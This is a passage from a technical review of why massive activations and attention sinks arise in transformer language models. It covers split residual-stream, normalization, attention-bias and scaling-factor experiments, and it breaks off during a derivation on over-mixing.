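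The researchers trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors to find out what these outliers contained. A classifier given one outlier patch identified the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1 percent of the time, compared with 17.1 percent for an ordinary patch. Outliers were worse for predicting where in the image the patch came from, with 22.8 percent accuracy against 41.7 percent for ordinary patches. The model had apparently discarded the local content of uninformative patches and used their vectors to store information about the whole image.

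Darcet and colleagues then gave models a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. The long vectors disappeared from the patches under all three training methods they tried, and a single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. Classification accuracy hardly changed (from 84.3 to 84.8 percent for DINOv2). On one benchmark for finding objects without labels, a method that relies on clean patch vectors improved from 35.3 to 55.4.

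In that case, the outliers arose because one set of vectors served two purposes, and giving one purpose its own place removed the outliers from the patches. The parallel with language models is loose, because registers add tokens to the sequence to hold the stored information, whereas Vemula's design adds a second vector to every token to hold the answer.

### How Ledger Residuals split the stream

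Vemula's architecture, Ledger Residuals, keeps two vectors for each token. The model can erase content from the scratch stream $D$ (for "deliberation"). It can only add to the readout channel $C$ (for "commitment"), as in an accountant's ledger. Four equations outline the design.

Each layer begins by reading a mixture of the two:

$$x_l = \mathrm{mix}_l(D_l, C_l).$$

A layer can therefore use both the scratch work and what earlier layers have committed. It then processes $x_l$ with the usual attention and feed-forward computations.

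The layer next updates the scratch stream, erasing some of the old content and writing something new:

$$D_{l+1} = D_l - \beta_l\, k_l\,(k_l^\top D_l) + w_l.$$

Here $k_l$ is a vector of length 1, and $k_l^\top D_l$ measures how much the stream contains along it. The gate $\beta_l$ sets the fraction to remove, and $w_l$ is the new content. If the stream contains 5 along $k_l$, then $\beta_l = 1$ removes all 5 and $\beta_l = 0.5$ removes 2.5. Content perpendicular to $k_l$ is unchanged.

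The erase term comes from Deep Delta Learning, the architecture that Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for pure accumulation. Their rule for an ordinary, unsplit stream is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \beta_l\,(v_l - k_l^\top x_l)\,k_l,$$

where $v_l$ is a target value. With $\beta_l = 1$, the component along $k_l$ becomes exactly $v_l$, whatever it was before, so the later layer in the earlier example gets its 2 without having to guess whether the old value was 5 or 6.

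Zhang and colleagues tested whether the erasing itself matters. In a model with 124 million parameters, the rule lowered the validation loss from the standard transformer's 2.8543 to 2.8482. When they removed only the erase term, the loss rose to 2.8608, higher than the standard transformer's. The differences are small, and each loss comes from a single training run, but a second version of the architecture with a larger stream also did worse without the erase term.

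Erasure makes massive activations easier to remove. In a standard stream, a late block has to produce −2,622 to cancel a value of 2,622, whereas in $D$, a layer can clear a value of any size by choosing the right direction and setting the gate to 1.

The update of the readout channel has no erase term:

$$C_{l+1} = C_l + g_l\,P(u_l).$$

The layer produces a vector $u_l$ for the answer, and the learned map $P$ converts it to the form the readout channel uses. The gate $g_l$ determines how much of it enters the channel. A sparsity penalty during training discourages writing to the channel, so that the model does not copy all its intermediate computations into the answer. Later layers can offset an earlier entry in $C$ by adding its negative, as in an ordinary residual stream, but they have no operation that erases it.

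After the last layer $L$, the model computes its scores for the next token:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(C_L + \lambda D_L),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. During training, the weight $\lambda$ falls gradually to zero. Early on, the prediction can draw on the scratch stream, which presumably gives the layers time to learn what to put into $C$. By the end, the model decodes from $C$ alone.

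A standard transformer is a special case of this design. Let every layer read only $D$, set the erase gate to zero, leave $C$ empty and decode from $D$. If $w_l$ is the output of an ordinary block, the update becomes

$$D_{l+1} = D_l + F_l(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(D_l)),$$

which is the pre-norm equation with $D$ in place of $h$. The reduction is exact, so the standard model and the split model differ only in the parts that the hypothesis is about.

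### What Vemula measured

Because the usual thresholds do not carry over to small models, Vemula uses four measures that do not depend on absolute size.

Kurtosis describes how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extremes. For the $d$ entries of a vector $x$ with mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2\big)^2}.$$

Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3. A vector of 4,096 entries in which two are 2,622 and 1,547 and the rest are 0.2 has a kurtosis of about 2,500. High kurtosis reveals that there are outliers, but not whether they always occupy the same dimension or the same token. The other three measures fill that gap:

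- The fixed-dimension ratio compares the dimension with the largest values to a typical dimension.
- Persistence is the share of layers in which the same dimension is the largest. A value of 1 means that one dimension leads throughout the network.
- Start-token concentration compares the size of the outlier on the start token with its size on other tokens. A value of 1 means that it is equally large on both, and higher values mean that it belongs mainly to the start token.

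Vemula trained models of two sizes, with 160 million and 290 million parameters, on text from FineWeb-Edu. This is a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens of web pages that a classifier selected for educational quality, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes. At each size there were four configurations, with one training run for each:

- a standard transformer;
- a standard transformer with QK-normalization, which normalizes queries and keys before the model computes attention scores and which earlier work had found to shrink outliers;
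- Ledger Residuals;
- Ledger Residuals with a sparsity penalty six times as strong.

### The outlier returns in the readout channel

The models with 290 million parameters gave these results:

| Model and stream | Fixed-dimension ratio | Start-token concentration | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| With QK-normalization, residual stream | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
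| Ledger Residuals, readout channel $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 | 0.58 |
| Ledger Residuals with six times the penalty, readout channel $C$ | 6.3 | 4.69 | 0.96 |
| Ledger Residuals, scratch stream $D$ | 17.8 | 2.63 | 0.50 |

Contrary to the prediction, the readout channel developed an outlying dimension. It stood out only a quarter as much as the standard transformer's, with a ratio of 7.0 instead of 28.3. But it was more than three times as large on the start token as elsewhere, whereas the standard transformer's outlier was about the same size on the start token as elsewhere. The scratch stream also had an outlier, which had a higher ratio than the readout channel's and was somewhat less concentrated on the start token.

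Strengthening the sparsity penalty put more pressure on layers to add less to $C$. If the outlier were incidental, one might expect it to shrink first. Its ratio fell slightly, from 7.0 to 6.3, while its concentration on the start token rose from 3.36 to 4.69 and the share of layers in which the same dimension led rose from 58 to 96 percent.

QK-normalization reduced the ratio about as much as the split did, but the remaining outlier was distributed differently. It was only about an eighth as large on the start token as on other tokens, and the same dimension was the largest in only half of the layers. Two models can therefore have nearly the same ratio even though only one has a start-token outlier.

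At 160 million parameters, too, the outlier in the split model's readout channel was strongly concentrated on the start token, while the concentration in the standard transformer was close to 1.

Moving the outlier had no measurable effect on performance. At each size, the four configurations reached about the same validation perplexity. At 290 million parameters, it ranged from 55.4 to 57.7, a difference of about 0.04 nats. That is close enough for comparing outliers, but the difference is larger than the improvements Zhang and colleagues report for Deep Delta Learning, so a benefit or harm of that size could go undetected. The models also predicted text poorly for their size. On the same collection of text, Zhang and colleagues' standard model with 354 million parameters reached a perplexity of 13.5 after 49 billion training tokens. Differences in tokenization can make perplexities hard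 to compare, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Vemula also stored the trained weights at lower precision. Eight-bit weights did not raise perplexity, and four-bit weights raised it by about 1.3 percent, with no distinguishable difference between the configurations. This test rounds the weights but leaves the activations at full precision, so it does not directly measure the difficulty that massive activations cause for low-precision inference.

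### Vemula's conclusion

Vemula concludes that massive activations are architecturally robust, because they reappear in whichever representation the model decodes from. Vemula thinks the simplest explanation is that the model relies on them as a channel that does not depend on the text and can serve as an attention sink and a bias term. A protected readout channel changes where the model builds these activations but does not remove the need for them. Vemula considers the sparsity experiment the strongest evidence, because limiting what the model may commit made the activations more pronounced.

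This conclusion has to be consistent with earlier experiments in which changes to the architecture shrank massive activations with little or no loss in performance. Vemula accepts those results and distinguishes the magnitude of the outlier from its structure, meaning a fixed dimension that stands out on the start token. The split reduces the magnitude, and other methods, including QK-normalization, can too. But the structure came back even when the model had a separate channel for its answer, and Vemula takes this as support for the view that massive activations are functionally necessary. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar outcome for a different change. Forcing one set of weights to read the massive dimensions did not make other weights read them, and the massive activations remained.

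Vemula does not claim to know what the function is. The feature might serve as an attention sink, a bias term, a gradient regulator or some mixture of these, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

Vemula also lists several limits. The largest model tested is far smaller than those with the most extreme massive activations. The absolute values in the tested models are modest and fade towards the final layer, although the start-token pattern persists across most of the network. Vemula trained each configuration only once, always on English web text. The only measures of performance were perplexity and weight quantization. Vemula suggests that activation quantization, or a task that depends heavily on the answer representation, would be a more demanding test. A protected channel built another way might behave differently, though Vemula thinks this less likely because the result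 held at two model sizes and under two sparsity penalties.

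## The view that they are a by-product of normalization

Unlike Vemula, who split the residual stream in two and kept pre-norm, Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept a single stream and changed the normalization. In their experiments, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520 in one design and to 92 in another, while prediction got no worse and most attention sinks remained. They conclude that massive activations are an artifact of pre-norm, which lets unbounded values accumulate. In their account, the model uses these values to create attention sinks but does not strictly require them.

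### Why huge values are possible and useful

Pre-norm lets a block write a value of any size into the residual stream. When that value is very large, the norm on the next block's input turns the residual vector into a nearly constant one, from which an attention sink can form.

The benefit levels off long before the values reach the thousands, because further growth hardly changes what attention receives. In a vector of 4,096 entries where one is large and the rest are 0.2, RMSNorm with gains of 1 turns a large entry of 10 into 39, one of 100 into 63.5 and one of 3,818 into 64.0. If two start tokens both have a value of 100 in the same dimension and their small entries are unrelated, their vectors already have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

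### The training runs

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. They report a budget of 100 billion tokens per run, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion. For each model they report the perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio (the share of attention heads that have a sink).

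To compute the sink ratio, they feed the model sequences of $T = 64$ tokens and average the attention that each position $k$ receives in a given head:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{tk}.$$

A head has a sink if $\alpha_k$ exceeds 0.3 for some position $k$ in the first half of the sequence. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the start token would get an average of about 0.07. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) chose the threshold in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* because it is strict and not very sensitive to sequence length, though they say there is no principled way to find the best value.

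The baseline has a sink ratio of 46.0 percent, or about 471 of its 1,024 heads. Gu and colleagues' version of the measure, which considers only the start token, gives 92 percent for the released LLaMA2-7B, so the test models do not closely resemble a fully trained model. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training budget, the sink ratio rose to 63.3 percent while the largest activation fell to 1,848, so more sinks do not require larger activations.

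| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm, gated feed-forward block) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra norm on block outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Norm on block outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Feed-forward block without a gate (GeLU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
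| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

### Normalizing what the blocks write

The second row of the table is sandwich normalization, which adds an RMSNorm at the end of each block:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big).$$

With gains of 1, a block can now add at most 64 to any dimension, whereas a block in LLaMA2-7B adds more than 2,600. Reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks writing to the same dimension, or one block with a learned gain above 8. The sink ratio barely changed, and perplexity improved slightly.

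The QK variant in the third row also normalizes block outputs, but it replaces the norm on block inputs with norms on the queries and keys only. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer from its low peak that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. But massive activations may be absent here because they became harmful, not because they stopped being useful for attention. A huge entry would still determine the direction of a key in this design, so it could still produce a constant key. Without a norm on the input, however, the same entry would also enter the value vectors at full size, and every head with a sink would pass it on to other tokens.

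*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) confirms that output normalization does not hurt prediction. Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, using five random seeds per design. Adding output norms and a norm on the embeddings lowered the average loss at every size, for example from 3.20 to 3.11 in the largest models. With these norms, the hidden states grew roughly linearly with depth, whereas in pre-norm models they grew exponentially. Kim and colleagues also call this overall growth "massive activations", but they measured the average size and variance of the hidden states rather than single values in fixed dimensions, so their results support the claim about accumulation more than the claim about outliers.

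Changing how layers add to the residual stream can have a similar effect. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) compares a pre-norm model with two architectures that replace the plain running sum of layer outputs. The pre-norm model developed massive activations after its seventh layer, while the other two had no significant ones.

### Reduced is not the same as absent

A massive activation can shrink and still meet the usual definition, which requires a value above both 100 and about 1,000 times the median. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) rescaled the weights of a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters during training, which cut its largest activation from 1,416 to 235. The median also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2, so 235 still counts as massive.

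By this definition, the QK variant has no massive activations, because its peak of 92 is below 100. It predicts as well as the baseline, which is evidence that massive activations are replaceable at this scale and by this measure. The sandwich model is harder to classify because Sun, Canziani and colleagues report no medians. Its peak of 520 exceeds 100, but it is 1,000 times the median only if the median is 0.52 or less.

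Whether the surviving peaks can still produce attention sinks also depends on the typical size of the other entries. If those are around 0.2, as in LLaMA2-7B, a value of 92 makes up 98 percent of the vector's squared length, and the token's key is nearly constant. The sinks may then work much as before, with smaller peaks. But output normalization probably makes ordinary entries larger. If each of 64 blocks adds a vector with a root-mean-square size of 1 in an unrelated direction, ordinary entries reach about 8 by the end. A value of 92 would then account for only 3 percent of the squared length, and one of 520 for about half. If ordinary entries are that large, the sinks in the QK variant must form in another way.

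Vemula's distinction between magnitude and structure raises the same problem, because a peak value does not show whether one dimension still stands out on the start token. In Vemula's experiment, one dimension still stood out after the outlier's relative size fell by a factor of four.

Whether massive activations are found also depends on where they are measured. Gu and colleagues trained small models, with about 60 million parameters, in the older post-norm layout, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition. The sink ratio fell only from 18.2 to 13.5 percent. The hidden states passed between layers, where massive activations are usually measured, had none, but the vectors just before the normalization did. A block in a sandwich model could likewise produce huge values that its output norm then scales down.

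Google's open models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both the input and the output of each block, and Owen and colleagues found massive activations in every version they examined. In Gemma 3, some values exceed 65,504, the largest number that the common 16-bit format can hold. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced these values to the output norm itself. The norm can produce such values because it multiplies the normalized output by a learned gain. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a gain of 1,024 would let one block write 65,536, just above the limit, and several blocks with smaller gains could exceed it together. In several of these models, the values do climb from layer to layer instead of jumping to a plateau.

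However, Gemma's start token is much less extreme relative to other tokens. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found that the start token's vector norm peaked at 11 times the ordinary size in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 310 times in Llama-3.1-8B, a pre-norm model. This may be partly because Gemma-3-12B also has massive activations on ordinary words, such as "polished" and "cold".

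In OLMo-2-7B, by contrast, Owen and colleagues found no massive activations, although they found them in its predecessor, OLMo-7B. Like the QK variant, OLMo 2 normalizes block outputs, queries and keys but not block inputs. The released models therefore show the same pattern as the training runs, in that massive activations can survive an added output norm but are absent when the model also stops normalizing block inputs. This match is only suggestive, because the models differ in many other ways. Still, it makes "pre-norm" a slightly misleading name for the cause. Leaving outputs unnormalized makes it easy for values to grow, but normalizing the input makes large values useful and keeps them from doing damage.

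### Whether activations and sinks need each other

In the normalization experiments, attention sinks persisted even though the activations became much smaller. Chen and colleagues found a similar separation by weakening the gradients that flow back through the value vectors. Several other changes affect both sinks and massive activations, but the results do not all support the same conclusion.

The feed-forward variants all keep massive activations and sinks. The GeLU version, which does not multiply two projections of its input, still reaches 3,369, so activations can reach nearly full size without the quadratic amplifier. A larger peak also does not mean a higher sink ratio, since the attention-only model has the smallest peak in this group and the highest ratio. This would be expected if an activation of a few hundred is already enough to make the start token's key constant. All these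 models use pre-norm, so the results fit the claim that normalization, not the feed-forward block, is the common cause.

Other changes weaken both attention sinks and massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced the length of the queries and keys from 128 to 8, the sink ratio dropped to 4.1 percent and the largest activation to 291, though perplexity also rose to 11.3. They argue that such short keys have too few dimensions to separate the start token's key from the others. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which removes the need for sinks because a head's weights no longer have to sum to one. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sink ratio fell from 45.1 to 2.5 percent, and no massive activations formed. The validation loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax. Massive activations apparently shrink or fail to form when heads have little need for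 sinks or cannot easily create them.

The context-length runs complicate the view that massive activations are a by-product of normalization. In these runs, Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept the architecture the same and changed which sequence positions counted towards the training loss.

| Positions counted in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
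| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Without the early positions, most sinks disappeared, while the largest activation grew about tenfold in two of the runs. With the maximum length reduced to 1,024 or 256 instead, the sink ratio stayed above 42 percent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction. A head that should use only nearby words can put its spare attention on the start token and so ignore everything in between. A model that never predicts from a short context needs this less.

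These runs are the best evidence that massive activations can exist without widespread sinks, but every model's sink ratio comes from 64-token sequences, and the models in the last four rows received no training signal for predictions at positions that early. Their heads might still form sinks in the long texts on which they were trained. Even a true ratio of 13 percent would leave more than 130 heads with sinks, enough for massive activations to serve a function. The growth in size is harder to explain by any role in attention, since RMSNorm produces almost the same output for a value of 38,470 as for one of 3,818. Its cause more likely lies in the training process, as in the gradient-regulation view.

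The runs show that sinks can form without massive activations of the usual size, but they give weaker evidence that massive activations can form without sinks.

### Separable does not mean useless

Sun, Canziani and colleagues go a step further when they describe the overlap of the two phenomena as reflecting no underlying functional necessity. Their evidence shows that a model can make sinks in another way, but not that massive activations do nothing in the models that have them, or that their only possible function is to create sinks. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the ICML 2026 version of their paper, says that massive activations function as implicit parameters by giving the start token a nearly constant vector across layers, which the model can use like a learned setting. The paper uses the term "architectural artifact" mainly for the fact that massive activations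 and sinks occur together.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, also from ICML 2026, proposes that sinks and massive activations have separate functions in preventing attention from mixing tokens too much. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens.

The division of labour is easiest to see in the output of a single head for the token at position $t$:

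$$a_{t1}v_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{t} a_{tj}v_j.$$

If the start token receives a weight of 0.9, the other tokens share the remaining 0.1, so little of their content enters the sum. But the head also adds 0.9 times the start token's value vector $v_1$ to every later token, so $v_1$ has to be small for those tokens to stay nearly unchanged.

A massive activation makes this easy to arrange. It fixes the start token's value vector in the same way as its key. In the earlier example,

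$$v_1 \approx 55\,u_a + 33\,u_b,$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the columns of the value matrix for those dimensions. If training makes a suitable combination of these two columns small, $v_1$ is small for every text, whatever the first word is. Gu and colleagues did find that the start token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual vector is far longer.

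The theory also aims to explain why explicit attention biases, gates and normalization layers can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. Biases can do this because they give each head a place to put its attention with its own learned value vector, which can be small whatever the residual stream contains. Gates fit the theory less well, since the ones that worked best for Sun, Canziani and colleagues also removed nearly all the sinks.

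An intervention supports the proposed division of labour. When massive activations were entirely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could bring the sinks back. This should not have worked if massive activations were needed to attract attention. The result makes sense if they serve to keep the sink from adding unwanted content, because a sink without a value vector adds nothing.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, 2026) proposes a broader function for massive activations. In this theory, models mix information widely in the early layers, work with compressed representations and little mixing in the middle layers, and refine individual tokens in the final layers. Massive activations control both the attention and the compression. If this is right, a model that kept its attention sinks but lost its massive activations would differ from a standard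 model in its middle layers, even if its perplexity were the same.

The models with output normalization kept nearly all their sinks, so each sink head still adds the start token's value vector to later tokens with a large weight. If massive activations normally keep that vector small, the mixing theory implies that these models either keep it small in some other way or work despite the extra mixing. Comparing the length of the start token's value vectors in the baseline and the QK variant would help show which.

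## The view that they supply a bias attention needs

Experiments with normalization can show that a model does not require massive activations, but not what they do in models that have them. Sun, Chen and colleagues propose that the activations act as biases. In a linear layer, $y = Wx + b$, the bias $b$ is a learned constant that the layer adds to its output for every input $x$. On this view, attention needs a similar constant but has no parameter for it, so the model stores one in the vectors of a few tokens.

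### Setting the values to zero and to their means

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in two trained models at the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B) and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They set the activations to zero in one test and to their average values over 100 texts in the other.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on PG-19 | Mean accuracy on five benchmarks |
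|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

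Three of the five benchmarks offer two possible answers and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would score about 40 percent on average. Both models did no better than that with at most four values set to zero. As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, which did not hurt performance. This control is not very demanding, because changing a value from 0.2 to 0 hardly alters the vector, so the comparison with the mean is more informative.

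Setting the massive activations to zero greatly damages the model's predictions, so later layers must use them. Replacing them with an average does no damage, even though it would erase any information they carried about the text. Later layers must therefore rely on the values being present but not on how they vary, which means the activations act as a constant.

In LLaMA2-7B, the result of the mean test was almost certain in advance. The largest value varies by only about 5 percent from text to text, and the two massive activations on a token keep a nearly fixed ratio, so RMSNorm removes most of the variation before it can affect any block. The tests also cannot show what the constant is for, because in the rescaling and gradient-regulation views, too, massive activations are large values that need not carry information about the text.

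Owen and colleagues repeated both tests on a wider range of models, with a beginning-of-text marker in front of each text. Averaging was almost harmless in every model that had massive activations, but the effect of zeroing varied widely. Zeroing raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, from 9.07 to 6,249 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B. The increase was much smaller in Gemma-2-9B, from 6.38 to 7.09, and in Gemma-3-12B, from 5.49 to 5.52. Perplexity changed by less than 1 percent in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B.

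They found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. Zeroing tends to do more damage in models where the values jump within the first few layers and then stay constant, although there are exceptions. This is possibly because the test edits only one layer, and if a model builds up its massive activations gradually, later layers can add much of the value back. If zeroing does no harm, the model may not need the values, or it may have restored them.

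### A constant in the output of attention

To find out what the constant does, Sun, Chen and colleagues looked at the output of attention. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of tokens that carry massive activations. The output for the token at position $t$ then splits into two sums:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} a_{tj} v_j + \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{C}} a_{tj} v_j .$$

The second sum contains what the head retrieves from the rest of the text. In the example "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $\mathcal{C}$ consists of "Summer" and the first period. In LLaMA2-7B, the first sum was nearly the same vector for every token. The researchers then compared four other short texts at layers 3, 15 and 30, and within each layer the first sum was again very similar across texts. Attention thus adds nearly the same vector everywhere, as it would if it had a bias parameter.

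This follows because massive activations produce nearly constant value vectors. Only the weights $a_{tj}$ can still vary, and if most tokens give about the same weight to $\mathcal{C}$, the sum hardly changes.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also suggest why models store the constant on these tokens. The start token is the only one that every position can attend to. Periods and newlines have little meaning of their own, so overwriting their vectors loses little information. The values may appear only after a few layers because the model first has to process these tokens and pass their content on to others. In LLaMA2-7B, however, the values are already present after layer 2, which leaves very few layers for this processing.

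### Why a head needs somewhere harmless to put its weight

Many attention heads contribute only occasionally. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector of any token and the marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none when it isn't.

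A head needs an arrangement like this because softmax weights sum to one, so it cannot produce zero by giving every token a weight of zero. The value vectors could cancel each other out, but whether they do depends on the text. The reliable solution is to put nearly all the weight on one token whose value vector is close to zero, or at least always the same.

The start token is well suited to absorbing spare attention. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B it has much shorter keys than other tokens, and shorter values. An attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Since the start token's key is short, its high scores must come from the angle, which is small for most queries. Gu and colleagues compare this attention sink to a bias in the keys, which stores spare attention and contributes little to the output.

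Gu and colleagues' experiments with sigmoid attention show that the sum of the attention weights matters more for sinks than the exponential function in softmax. The sigmoid models without sinks had no constraint on this sum. When Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so that they summed to one, the sinks returned.

The apostrophe head also shows that a sink can work without a massive activation. It is in the first layer, so it reads the token embeddings before any block has written to the residual stream. The marker is the same token in every text, so its embedding is enough to identify it. When a text has no marker, the start token can be any word, so the model has to give it a recognizable vector in some other way.

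### Giving attention its own bias

If models create massive activations because attention lacks a bias, adding one should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token. These explicit attention biases enter the softmax along with the real tokens. The extra key receives the share

$$s_t = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\exp(q_t \cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}) + \sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})},$$

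and the real tokens divide the remaining $1 - s_t$ among themselves. The head's output becomes

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j + s_t\, v'.$$

They trained three versions of GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens each: a standard model, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with explicit attention biases. All three reached a validation score of 3.04. The researchers call this perplexity, but it is more likely the average loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 21.

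Massive activations formed in the standard model and in the model with the sink token, but not in the model with explicit biases. In that model, the largest activations grew gradually with depth, and most of the attention went to the extra key, even in the first layer.

The sink token probably failed to remove massive activations because it still has a vector in the residual stream, and each head has to compute a key and a value from that vector after normalization. A massive activation keeps the normalized vector nearly constant from layer to layer. The explicit biases don't require a massive activation because each head learns its $k'$ and $v'$ directly instead of computing them from the residual stream.

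GPT-2 is an odd model for this test because it barely depends on its massive activations once they have formed. Owen and colleagues zeroed them with hardly any effect, and Li's clamping experiments left the model's attention sink intact. The test shows that explicit biases can stop massive activations from forming, but the same result would be stronger evidence in a model like LLaMA2-7B, which fails without them.

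### A constant or a way to turn a head down

The word "bias" suggests that the constant $s_t v'$ is what matters. But attention to the extra key also reduces the weight on everything else. Let $m_t$ be the output of ordinary softmax attention over the real tokens. With explicit biases, the output is exactly

$$o_t = (1 - s_t)\,m_t + s_t\,v'.$$

Attention to the start token likewise adds a near-constant term and shrinks the content from other tokens.

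To separate the two effects, *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained five versions of GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens each.

| Output of a head | What the version adds to standard attention | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| $m_t$ | Nothing | Present |
| $m_t + v'$ | A fixed constant | Present |
| $m_t + s_t\,v'$ | A constant whose size depends on the context | Present |
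| $(1 - s_t)\,m_t + s_t\,v'$ | The same constant, with less content from real tokens | Absent |
| $g_t\,m_t$ | A learned factor that scales the output according to the input | Absent |

The third and fourth versions add the same constant term, but only the fourth also reduces the contribution of the real tokens, and only the fourth prevents massive activations. The last version prevents them too, without any constant term. An and colleagues conclude that massive activations serve as a scaling factor that depends on the context. Their measurements of trained models fit this conclusion. The share of attention that goes to the tokens with massive activations ranges from about 20 to 95 percent across heads and tokens, so even a constant value vector does not always make a constant contribution.

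The version with the scaling factor predicted as well as the standard one, with a perplexity of 26.95 against 27.24 on WikiText2.

One experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues fits this view less well. They fixed both $k'$ and $v'$ at zero, which removes the constant but leaves a place for unwanted attention, so that the output is $(1 - s_t)\,m_t$. Massive activations still formed. This may be because a zero key always has a score of zero. To send 90 percent of its attention there in a text of 1,000 tokens, a head has to lower the scores of all the real tokens to about −9.1. A learned key makes this easier, because the head can raise the score of the extra key instead. Giving heads a way to turn themselves down may therefore not prevent massive activations if it is hard to use.

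An and colleagues also suggest how the demand for scaling produces large values. A head needs widely separated scores to put nearly all of its weight on one token, but normalization compresses the inputs used to compute those scores, so the feed-forward blocks compensate by writing larger numbers. This can explain why one dimension dominates the start token's vector, but not why its values reach the thousands, since values that large bring attention almost no further benefit.

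### Keeping tokens from blending together

According to Barbero and colleagues, the ability to turn heads down matters for the whole network. Each attention block mixes information between tokens. In a deep network processing a long text, repeated mixing can make the token vectors so similar that the model cannot distinguish them. The researchers call this over-mixing and argue that attention sinks limit it.

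An extreme case is rank collapse. If $V$ is the matrix whose $n$ rows are the token vectors in the last layer, rank collapse means that

$$\Big\| V - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top V \Big\|_F < \Delta$$

for a small $\Delta$. (The vector $\mathbf{1}$ consists of $n$ ones, so the second term replaces every row with the average row, and the norm measures how far the tokens are from their average.) In a network with only attention layers and no residual connections, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth. Real transformers are better protected, since residual connections preserve each token's own vector, but the tendency remains.

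Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much a small change in the token at position $i$ affects the token at position $j$ after $L$ layers. They derive the bound

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\, \bar a^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

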